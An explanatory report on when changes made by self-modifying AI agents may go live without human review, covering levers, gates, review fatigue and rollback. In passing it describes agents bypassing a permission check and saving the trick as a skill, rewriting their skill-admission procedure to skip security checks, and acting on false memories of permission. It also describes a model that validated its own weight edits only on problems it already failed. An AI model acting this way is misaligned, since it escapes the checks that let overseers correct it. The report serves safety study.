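# Which changes may a self-modifying AI system make without human review?

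## What can an AI system change about itself?

An AI system modifies itself when it makes a lasting change to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. A modern language model has billions of them. The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that prepare its input and act on its output. A model whose harness lets it work through many steps, such as searching files, running programs or writing to customers, is usually called an agent.

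In most products, people maintain all of these parts and the system only uses them, but some agents now modify the parts too. The idea is older than language models. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) names EURISKO, a program described in a 1983 paper, as one of the idea's ancestors. EURISKO revised its own rules of thumb. Ordinary software teams can now run such systems, and they have to decide which changes may go live before a person has approved them.

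Correcting an answer does not change the system itself. A coding agent may run its program, find an error and rewrite the program ten times before handing it over, but the next task will still start from the same prompt, memory and weights. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, call this local improvement. They call updates that carry over into later sessions persistent adaptation, and changes to the procedure that produces, judges or accepts future updates recursive development. Wei and colleagues offer a practical test for the boundary between correcting an answer and changing the system, which is that the system has to store the revision and load it in a later run. Learning a reusable procedure can pass this test, but adding lines to a log under a fixed rule does not.

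Gong and colleagues show why the boundary matters with two coding agents that make the same first mistake, using the same trick to get around a permission check. One gives an unsafe answer and saves nothing. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later work. A model later trained on that work may also pick up the habit.

### The parts that can change

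Text is the easiest part for an AI system to edit. An agent's prompt usually contains its instructions, and some agents also keep a file that describes their character and working habits. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a running agent called Aineko that can edit its own character files. Changing a few words in such a file can have a large effect. In a small experiment, Tallam replaced a description that called for care and openness about uncertainty with one that called for "concise, decisive, and action-oriented" answers. On five work tasks with incomplete information, the average thoroughness score, graded by a second model, fell from 7.0 to 4.4 out of 7. Tallam made that edit by hand, but it would have the same effect if the agent made it.

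An agent's memory holds what it recorded in earlier sessions. For example, an agent might record that a certain team wants the next step first and the caveats later. This looks like a note about a customer, but it works like an instruction. Memory entries can also be false. Gong and colleagues cite EAL-Bench, a test in which agents with false memories of having permission take unauthorised actions.

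Skills and tools are procedures that an agent writes once and reuses. Wei and colleagues report a simulated office job in which the coding agent Codex processed spreadsheets from different regions of a company. It wrote one tool to look up entries in batches and another to summarise them. Tool calls on the first task fell from 13 to 3, although the task took 55% longer and used 16% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The savings began with the second task and reached about 110,000 tokens after five tasks. Wei and colleagues note that their two sets of figures for resource use do not quite agree and that nobody has repeated the runs.

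An agent can also revise the harness code itself, which controls what the model reads and what happens when a tool fails. Wei and colleagues describe HarnessOpt, a method that improved the spreadsheet previews a model receives, the checks on its output and the recovery from failed tool calls. The small model GPT-5.4-nano rose from 30% to 77% on a spreadsheet benchmark with no change to its weights. The much stronger GPT-5.5 had scored 37% with the initial harness. Costs differed across these runs, so the comparison is a poor guide to value for money, but it does show how much an agent's behaviour depends on code outside the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own source code, also modifies its harness.

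Weights are harder for an AI system to change. A model usually does so by writing training material for itself, which an ordinary training run then uses to produce new weights. The end of this section describes a more direct method that appeared in November 2026.

A system can also change its evaluator, which scores proposed changes, and its update procedure, which generates and admits them. In self-rewarding methods, for example, a model's own judgments help select what it learns from. Gong and colleagues describe a more direct case, in which an agent revises its procedure for admitting new skills so that the procedure skips the security checks. Such a revision affects every skill that comes afterwards, whereas an unsafe skill affects the tasks that call it. Wei and colleagues' scheme lets an agent revise its internal critics and even its update procedure, and by definition excludes only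 the final assessment that scores the outcome.

### Five layers, and what they leave out

Tallam sorts the changeable parts of a persistent agent into five layers, according to who sets them, how fast they change, and how well people can inspect and undo the changes.

| Layer | What it holds | How visible a change is | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | The base weights and general abilities | Only through behaviour | Evaluate from outside |
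| 2. Post-training alignment | Trained-in defaults, such as refusals | Only through behaviour | Run safety evaluations on the model |
| 3. Self-narrative | Character files and role prompts | High | Compare versions, approve, revert |
| 4. Memory | Stored experience and the rules for retrieving it | Medium | Read the entries, review what the agent tends to store |
| 5. Weight modification | Fine-tuning and other weight changes that the agent brings about | Very low | Keep old copies, test behaviour, control admission from outside |

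The agent starts with layers 1 and 2 and cannot alter them as such. It can modify the other three, where, according to Tallam, more consequential changes are harder to see. Editing the self-narrative changes an instruction, while editing the weights changes how the agent interprets it. The layers also affect each other. A new self-description changes what the agent chooses to remember, and those memories may become training data. Tallam combines these factors into a "governance load" score for each layer, but the inputs are illustrative, not measured.

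The stack has no layer for tools, harness code or the evaluator, although much current work edits harnesses. Code also does not fit the stack's order, which runs from visible, mild changes to hidden, serious ones. A reviewer can compare two versions of a program as easily as two versions of a character file, yet the spreadsheet results suggest that a code change can matter more than a change of model. The stack is useful for thinking about prompts, memory and weights, but the list of parts above is a safer guide for tools, harness code and the evaluator.

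### One round of change

Gong and colleagues write down a general round of self-improvement that covers the missing parts. The state of the system at time $t$ is $S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$, where $B_t$ is the hardware and basic platform, $A_t$ the collection of memories, skills, tools and workflows, and $\theta_t$ the weights. An updater $U_t$ generates possible changes and an evaluator $J_t$ guides the choice among them. In slightly simplified notation, one round then runs as follows:

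$$C_t = \mathrm{Propose}_{U_t}(S_t, X_t), \quad c_t = \mathrm{Select}_{J_t}(C_t), \quad S_{t+1} = \mathrm{Commit}(S_t, c_t)$$

The updater uses the current state and recent experience $X_t$ to propose a set of candidate changes $C_t$. The evaluator scores them, the selection rule picks one, $c_t$, and the last step commits it, producing the starting state for the next round. The equations don't guarantee that the committed change is an improvement. If a round changes $U_t$ or $J_t$, later rounds run under different rules, so Gong and colleagues want changes to those two tracked along with the rest.

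Suppose a company runs a support agent that can cancel subscriptions. Several customers complain that it closed their accounts when they had only asked how to cancel. The agent reviews the complaints overnight and proposes either adding the line "confirm before any cancellation" to its own prompt or adding a memory entry that lists the customers who complained. A test program replays old conversations with each change in place. The prompt line does better, so the selection rule picks it, and the commit step writes it into the file that the live agent loads in the morning.

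A *lever* is one kind of change that the system can make to itself, treated as a unit of permission. The company might grant the lever "add an instruction that makes the agent ask the customer first". It might also grant the much wider lever "edit the prompt", but that would also allow a line telling the agent to cancel without asking. A *trigger* is the condition that must hold before the agent may use the lever and the change may go live. For example, the trigger might require three complaints about unwanted cancellations within a month, and no drop in resolved requests when the test program replays 200 past conversations. The *checker* (many papers call it a verifier) is the program or model that evaluates the trigger and returns a verdict. In this case a short script can count the complaints, but deciding whether a replayed conversation resolved the customer's request probably takes a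 model. The *gate* is where the change is admitted, rejected or referred to a person.

A person can intervene at any step of the round. Before it starts, someone can decide what the system can change. At the proposal step, a reviewer can read the candidate line and reject it if it is confusing. At the evaluation step, the reviewer can read the replayed conversations alongside the checker or instead of it. People can also choose between the prompt line and the memory entry, and approve the commit. Gong and colleagues add that even a good test before the commit only provides evidence, and that the authority to approve a lasting update should stay separate from the ability to propose one. They also want a record linking each accepted update to its source and test results, so that people can trace and repair a bad one.

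A change can be self-modification even if a human approves it. Wei and colleagues say explicitly that admitting a change may require human approval. The question of going without review is therefore only whether a particular change may go from proposal to commit without a person looking at it, even though people chose the lever and wrote the trigger beforehand.

### A model that edited its own weights

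In the support example, the agent writes one sentence that anyone can read. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from November 2026, describes a change at the far end of the range. The researchers gave an openly available model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and asked it to get better at competition mathematics. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a group at MIT had the frontier model GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model earlier that month, but in the new experiment the model edited itself.

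Each session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems, which served as a diagnosis. The model then worked in a Python workspace where it could read and overwrite its weights. It could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its internal activity. The workspace blocked gradients and optimisers, which ordinary training uses, so every new weight value came from code the model had written. The framework tested an edit by having the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds.

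The diagnosis pointed to answers that never ended. Under a tight length limit, about 80% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those it finished were correct. In the first version of the experiment, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. The edit it submitted raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, a barely significant gain (p = 0.038). In the second version, the framework tested the edit once on reserved practice problems that the model could not read, and the model then submitted or withdrew it. Fan and colleagues report that in the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times.

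| Session | The edit | Gain on the reserved problems (points) | Gain on the 490 unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | Reversed what the last layer writes along one direction of activity, at four times the strength | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

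The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8%. According to the model's explanation, the edit makes certain layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Consistent with this, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The gain therefore seems to come largely from finishing more answers, and it might shrink with a higher token limit.

The two columns of gains are useful for judging the check as a gate. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 scored the same on the check, but in the final test one gained almost nothing and the other gained the most of any edit. Different length limits in the check and the final test may explain some of this difference, and so may noise, since the check's standard error was 1.2 points for both edits. Either way, the check could catch an edit that did nothing (the model withdrew two that scored +0.2), but it was too coarse to rank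 the edits that passed.

Fan and colleagues also write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, but this depends on the order in which the sessions happened to run. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one without any check of which was better. If session 8 had come before session 1, the same rule would have replaced a model at 63.8% accuracy with one at 57.8%.

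Smaller models of the same family, Qwen3.5, failed at the same task with the same tools. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion kept adding edits even though its own tests showed that the edited version solved nothing, and it withdrew them only at the end. The one with 9 billion tested its edits only on problems that it already got wrong, which could not reveal a loss, and then submitted them. Its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. In its first session, the largest model decided to withdraw its edit and wrote the code to do so in its last message, but the framework did not run code from last messages, so the edit stayed in storage. Fan and colleagues count the session as a withdrawal, but a live system would have committed the stored edit.

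In a second task, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise in a copy of the largest model, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, after which the copy solved 33.0% of unseen problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, which undid much of the repair. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%.

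All of these results come from one team and one model family, and all but some image tests of the repaired copy used mathematics problems. The Rio Times, in a machine-written report, had found no independent replication by 26 November, ten days after the preprint appeared. It also notes that the experiments measure accuracy and whether answers finish, so they don't show whether an edit affects anything else, such as the model's refusals. Fan and colleagues want every self-made model evaluated for safety and "confirmed by a person before it is used". A session takes about three hours, and the largest gains were achieved on a single graphics processor. At the rate of the eight reported sessions, one such machine would produce two or three new models a day for a person to confirm.

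## Why not have a person review every change?

The simplest rule would let no change go live until a person has approved it. The researchers behind the self-editing model want this for edited weights. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is much broader, and its first red line rules out any AI system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement came out of the second International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

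The signatories were writing about catastrophic risks, and they add that the line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. They probably were not thinking of a support agent that adds a sentence to its prompt, but their wording makes no exception for small improvements. It also doesn't specify whether people must approve each change separately. A company that permits a type of change and sets the conditions for it has explicitly approved something, even though nobody there has seen the specific change the system will make. The word "assistance" supports a stricter reading, in which a person takes part in each improvement.

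Later statements in the series kept the Beijing line only indirectly. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a September meeting in Venice, calls for developers to show national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. The London declaration of 2026 concentrates on cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives the clearest recent defence of the Beijing line. It argues that developers should honour the line until someone produces a strong safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. Hadfield took part in the Beijing meeting, according to the hosts' announcement,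 *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

### What a person adds

A person can object on grounds that nobody wrote down. Suppose the support agent proposes to offer every customer three discounts before it closes an account. Complaints about unwanted cancellations would fall, and most of the replayed conversations might still count as resolved, so a trigger built on those two numbers would allow the change. Someone reading the change would see that it obstructs customers who want to leave. The company could then add a condition against obstruction, but the next bad proposal may cause a different problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who similarly said that red lines for automated AI research become less related to the underlying danger as they become more concrete.

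Approving a change also makes someone responsible for it. If the new line costs customers money, the person who approved it has to explain why, and expecting this seems to change how people work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automated advice.

But it is only fair to hold a person responsible for a change they understand. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", and they discuss the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for the position of someone blamed for a system they could neither understand nor control. So the strongest case for having a person approve every change is a case for informed approval, which takes far longer than clicking a button. For people who fear that AI systems will improve themselves faster than anyone can follow, this slowness is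 an advantage.

### How much there is to read

The main objection is that people can't keep up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Most of this work is ordinary development under human direction, so these figures are only a rough guide to the volume that self-modifying agents would produce.

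The 80% figure measures who wrote the lines that reached production, not how many of them a person read or how well. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran that reviewer over old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The earlier process had missed those bugs, but the result does not show that human review had deteriorated.

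*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on review itself. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that must be accepted before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

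| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and because there were more reviewers, the company probably produced more reviews with comments than before. But the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. Each person seems to have done the same amount of careful reading as before while approving more changes.

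He and colleagues directly measured a fall in the coverage and depth of review. They did not measure whether reviewers caught a smaller share of bad changes, but the indirect signs of damage did not increase. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower harm, since their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

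The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. Bodkin and colleagues compared early-2024 pull requests from 224 organisations with later ones, up to mid-2026. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Comments per line are a weak proxy for review, since people may have little more to add about a change that is twice as long. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, but the rate fell below 30% for accounts that merge hundreds of changes a quarter, usually with automation. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than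 on human-written code. People may therefore review AI-written code quite thoroughly when they review it at all, but much of it gets no review.

### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose one change in 500 is bad and a reviewer receives 50 a day. She will see a bad one about once every ten working days. For the other changes, reading carefully takes much longer than just clicking "approve" and leads to the same verdict, so she is likely to stop reading carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The approval log won't show when she stopped.

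In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier (a checker, in this report's terms) blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

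The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. If a person had also reviewed every command the classifier allowed, the number of dangerous commands blocked would have risen from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have gone through.

These numbers come from a vendor explaining why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The commands were also dangerous in ways that a rule can describe, which favours a classifier. The experiment shows that people are poor at catching known dangers in a long run of routine prompts, but it does little to weaken the first argument for human review, which concerns objections nobody wrote down. Judging a single command is also a smaller task than judging a lasting change to an agent.

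People who have to approve every change may also switch the requirement off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Reviewers may also lose skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, all of which a reviewer needs to do.

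### What waiting costs

When a change repairs a fault, the fault keeps doing harm until someone approves the change. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem, and it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken two or three days. The company does not report how long approval took, but after a two-hour repair, even one day waiting for approval would account for most of the outage.

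A simple calculation shows when the wait is worth it. Let $p$ be the chance that a change is bad, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches a bad one, and $H$ the harm it would do if it went live. Let $w$ be the wait in days and $L$ the daily loss from the unrepaired fault. Leaving out the cost of the reviewer's time, approval beforehand pays when

$$p\,d\,H > (1-p)\,w\,L$$

Suppose the support agent wrongly closes five accounts a day, approval takes two days, 2% of its proposed repairs are bad, and the reviewer catches half of those. The agent would wrongly close about ten accounts during the wait, so review is worthwhile only if a bad repair would harm more than about 980 customers. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of bad repairs, like Anthropic's testers, that threshold would be about 3,600 customers.

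This doesn't mean that repairs should skip review. A repair can do damage of its own, as when the model that fixed a corrupted weight matrix also altered 19 healthy ones. The company may also be able to reduce $L$ easily by taking away the agent's power to cancel accounts and having staff handle cancellations until someone has read the fix.

### Four ways to use a reviewer

Between reading everything and reading nothing there are several arrangements, and a company can use different ones for different levers.

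| Arrangement | When a person looks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Before each change goes live | Reading time grows with the number of changes, and repairs wait |
| Review afterwards | After each change has gone live | Reading time is the same, and a bad change acts until someone finds it |
| Sampling | At a randomly chosen share of changes | Rare faults usually escape |
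| Escalation | When a stated signal appears | Nobody sees what the signal misses |

Approval beforehand is the only one of the four in which a person reviews every change before it can do harm. It may work better on larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap does suggest that one careful decision about a lever may be more useful than hundreds of quick decisions about its uses.

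If review happens after release, changes don't have to wait for it, and a person still reads each one. This suits urgent repairs, provided that the company can still undo the change when the reviewer gets to it. The review also needs a deadline, because people can easily ignore a backlog that doesn't delay any releases.

Reviewing a random sample of changes reduces how much people have to read. If a fraction $f$ of changes is faulty, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one is $1-(1-f)^n$. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan their comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without AI help. If a quarter of the work fails, 17 audits will find a failure with 99% probability. The same probability requires 90 audits if 5% of the work fails, and about 4,600 if 0.1% does. These figures assume that auditors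 recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise only half, the 90 audits become 182. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect that a whole process has gone wrong, but a poor way to stop a single disastrous change.

Under their proposal, a failed audit would halt every release that depends on the work, so people would have a reason to understand all of it, not only the part that auditors pick. Nobody has piloted this yet. If the proposal were applied to a self-modifying agent, it would be unclear whom to examine about a change that no person saw. The natural candidate is whoever allowed the agent to make that kind of change, since Bodkin and colleagues hold the person who directed the work accountable no matter how much of it AI did.

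Escalation relies on the checker to choose what people see. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Escalation keeps interruptions infrequent, which may help people take each one seriously. But in the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and a person who reviewed only flagged actions would not have seen those. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged changes would at least give an estimate of how many bad ones get through.

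All of these arrangements divide up reviewers' limited attention, and He and colleagues leave open how a company should do that. The median reviewer in their data commented on about three pull requests a month. If an agent proposes several hundred changes to itself in that month, the company has to decide which three the reviewer should read.

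## When can a change be undone?

One approach is to have a human review the changes that the company could not reverse. If the company can quickly reverse a bad change, it has less need to catch it beforehand. But "reversing" a change may mean restoring the file, restoring the agent's behaviour, or repairing what the agent did while the change was live, and a company can do one of these without the others.

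Suppose the support agent's instruction to offer three discounts goes live without review, and a week passes before anyone objects. An engineer can put the old prompt back in seconds. But during that week the agent may have stored memory entries such as "many customers stay after the second offer", and these could keep it pushing discounts even after the old prompt is restored. Even if the engineer finds and deletes the entries, some customers will already have paid for another month of a subscription they wanted to cancel.

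*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, similarly distinguishes between rolling back an agent's internal state, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offer any kind of rollback, and Ding and colleagues think even this number overstates how many can undo outside effects.

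### Measuring an undo

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) proposes three measures of how well an undo works. Wang and Qi both work at Uniphore, whose platform reads deployed agents' records and automatically revises the agents.

Their first measure, re-approval, is whether the undo has to pass the gate again. If the company kept the old version, the undo restores it and needs no new verdict ($g=0$). If nobody kept it, someone or something has to write a new undo, which must pass the same gate that let the mistake through ($g=1$).

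Restoration fidelity and blast radius both use a fixed set $P$ of probe tasks that the agent either passes or fails. Restoration fidelity, $\rho$, is the share of tasks with the same outcome after the undo as before the change. Blast radius, $\beta$, is the share of tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live. If $y_i$ is 1 when the agent passes task $i$ and 0 when it fails, then for a single run of each task

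$$\rho = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i^{\text{undone}} = y_i^{\text{before}}\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i^{\text{live}} \neq y_i^{\text{before}}\right]$$

An agent's outcomes vary between runs even when nobody has changed it. Wang and Qi therefore compared the unchanged agent with itself to get a noise floor for each measure. Its fidelity to itself was 0.95 on 20 tasks, and its blast radius was 0.08 on 50 tasks. Without these floors, one might blame a perfect undo for altering one task in 20.

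They then tested edits to an airline service agent's prompt on τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and a bookings database. Of its 50 airline tasks, 30 are for training and 20 are for testing.

| What they tested | Tasks | Measured | Noise floor | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the saved prompt | 20 | Fidelity 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.000 (−0.038 to 0.038) |
| Three undos written without the old prompt | 30 | Fidelity 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.07) |
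| Three approved changes while live | 50 | Blast radius 0.24, 0.28 and 0.24 | 0.08 | +0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |

Restoring the saved prompt brought back the old behaviour as closely as the test could measure. This was expected because the restored text was identical to the original, but it provides a baseline for the other results.

For the second test, Wang and Qi hid the old prompt and had their optimiser write an undo. The best of its three attempts still left one task in ten with a different outcome. The attempts were close rewrites of each other, so they count as fewer than three independent tests. The gate refused all three before they reached the final test, so Wang and Qi measured them on the training tasks, with a separate floor. The low fidelity score shows that the optimiser had produced another new agent instead of recovering the old one. It doesn't mean that the agent got worse,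 since the original passed 62% of the training tasks and the three rewrites passed 52% to 57%, a gap too small to be statistically significant.

The third test matters most for changes that go live without review. After correction for noise, the three changes altered the outcomes of about one task in six. (The researchers lost the data for a fourth.) Before correction, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average pass rate hardly moved. If a change to the support agent had the same reach, and the agent handled 200 conversations a day, about 100 customers would have received a different outcome after three days. Restoring the prompt on the fourth day would not reverse those outcomes. Some of the customers would be better off, but the company wouldn't know which. The probe tasks also leave out real side effects such as refunds, so Wang and Qi treat blast radius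 as a lower bound.

The paper sets two conditions for letting a change go live without review. One is that the old version is kept, and the other concerns the strength of the checker. The experiments covered only prompt edits, on a benchmark. The paper's classification of tools, skills and weights follows from its definitions and was not tested.

In Tallam's illustrative scores, weights are the hardest of the three self-modifiable layers to reverse, at 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.95 for character files. But under the classification above, both have $g=0$ on Uniphore's platform, because the platform keeps the previous weights and can switch back to them. Storage is a small obstacle, since a copy of the 27-billion-weight model that edited itself takes about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. So a change that nobody can read may still be easy to reverse, as long as someone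 kept the old version and notices that they need it.

### Testing the undo before the change goes live

A prompt is easy to save because it is a single block of text, but a change to the harness can affect a setting, a tool and an open network connection at once. In *EvoUndo*, a preprint by independent researchers (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a model writes an undo for each harness change, and the undo is tested before the change is admitted.

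1. A capture program records the values that the undo will need, including whether each one existed at all.
2. The change runs. If it creates something new, such as a network connection, the system keeps a receipt for it.
3. The undo runs, using the recorded values and the receipt.
4. A verifier compares the result with the original state. It ignores irrelevant differences, such as timestamps, in the parts that the change was supposed to affect. Everything else must match exactly.
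5. The test repeats from many different starting states.

If $s$ is the starting state, $m$ the change, $w$ the capture program, $r_m(s)$ the receipt and $u$ the undo, the restored state is

$$\hat{s} = u\big(m(s),\, w(s),\, r_m(s)\big)$$

and the undo passes if $\hat{s}$ is equivalent to $s$ often enough across the starting states. In the main experiment, it had to succeed from all ten states used for development and from at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden sets. One of the hidden sets contained unfamiliar kinds of state.

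If a change raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the harness afterwards contains only the 60. The capture program has recorded the 30, so the undo can restore it. An undo that always sets the timeout to 30 would also pass this test, but it would be wrong if the timeout had started at 300, or if there had been no timeout and the undo should delete the setting. The test states include both situations, so they would reveal the error.

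Saving one value is not enough to undo a change to middleware, the chain of components that each request passes through. Suppose a request goes through a login check and then a logger, and the agent puts a rate limiter in front of them. Deleting the first component would undo this change, but in another harness a high-priority component may already come first, and the same undo would delete that component instead. Order can also matter because a logger placed before the login check records requests that the check rejects. Sah and colleagues therefore record the positions in the chain and restore the components in order. If a change affects several parts of the harness, the undo has to reverse the steps from last to first.

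The open model gpt-oss-120b attempted 600 tasks once each. It produced 478 changes that did what the task required, but 197 of these (41%) had no working undo. A team that tests only whether a change works would have admitted all 197. Whether a useful change had a working undo depended heavily on which part of the harness it modified. All 96 useful changes to settings had one, but only one of the 76 useful middleware changes did.

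Most of those failures were caused by the tools for writing an undo, not by anything permanent about the change. Sah and colleagues compared two recovery languages, which are sets of operations that an undo may use. For each of the 197 changes, a fixed program with information that the model lacked tried to build an undo in each language. The model then had up to four attempts, with either general or detailed feedback on what had gone wrong.

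| Recovery language | Fixed program | Model, general feedback | Model, detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: settings, prompts, tools, routing | 48 | 0 | 38 |
| Extended: also middleware order, event listeners, files, network connections | 191 | 180 | 167 |

The program failed on the six remaining changes because of shortcuts in how it worked, and those changes may well have an undo. So a change made by a self-modifying agent may be irreversible only because the system has no operation for reversing it. But the success rate also depends on the model. On a subset of 96 failures, with the extended language and general feedback, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 85 and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B on 53.

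The number of starting states matters too. With two development states, 30 of the 179 undos that passed later failed a larger hidden test. With 20 development states, all 105 that passed also passed the hidden test, but the stricter test rejected 47 undos that would have met the final standard. If rejected undos go to human review, I expect most teams to prefer the stricter test, because a wrong rejection only adds some reading time.

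It is often easier to save the old values of whatever a change touches, then restore them if the change has to be undone. Sah and colleagues tested ways to undo one change while keeping a later one. Restoring a full copy of the harness failed in all 300 cases because it also wiped out the later change. Restoring only the saved values succeeded in all 300 cases when the later change affected a different part, and in 159 when it affected the same part. The model-written undos succeeded in 243 and 131 cases respectively, and never succeeded where restoring saved values failed. So a company should save the affected values wherever it can, and undo a bad change before making others to the same part.

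Undoing a change can break later work that depends on it, even if the earlier state is restored correctly. If the agent adds a tool and then writes a skill that calls it, removing the tool breaks the skill. *DART* (2026) describes the general problem for agents that roll back one step of a task but keep the later steps, which may not be compatible with the restored state.

### What stays in memory

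The harness test checks stored state, on the assumption that restoring the state also restores behaviour. Tallam tested this assumption for an agent that also has a memory. In the experiment with the two character descriptions, the agent also had a set of conversations under the new, more decisive description. Users asked for speed and few caveats, and the agent could store their requests. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. A second model scored the agent's answers to five work tasks from 1 to 7 for how decisive their style was.

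| Description | Memory | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| New | None | 7.0 |
| New | From the conversations | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | From the conversations | 5.4 |

The new description and the memory together had raised the score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the original description came back:

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = \frac{3.4}{5.0} = 0.68$$

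Tallam calls this the hysteresis ratio. A ratio of 0 means that the old behaviour fully returned, and a ratio of 1 means that restoring the file had no effect.

The result rests on five tasks, one model family and scores from a model acting as judge. The scale also ends at 7, so the original shift may have been larger than 5.0 and the true ratio smaller. More seriously, the experiment had no agent that kept the original description throughout the conversations. One user asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent with the original description might have stored the same request and become just as decisive, in which case the 3.4 points would come from the users rather than the edit.

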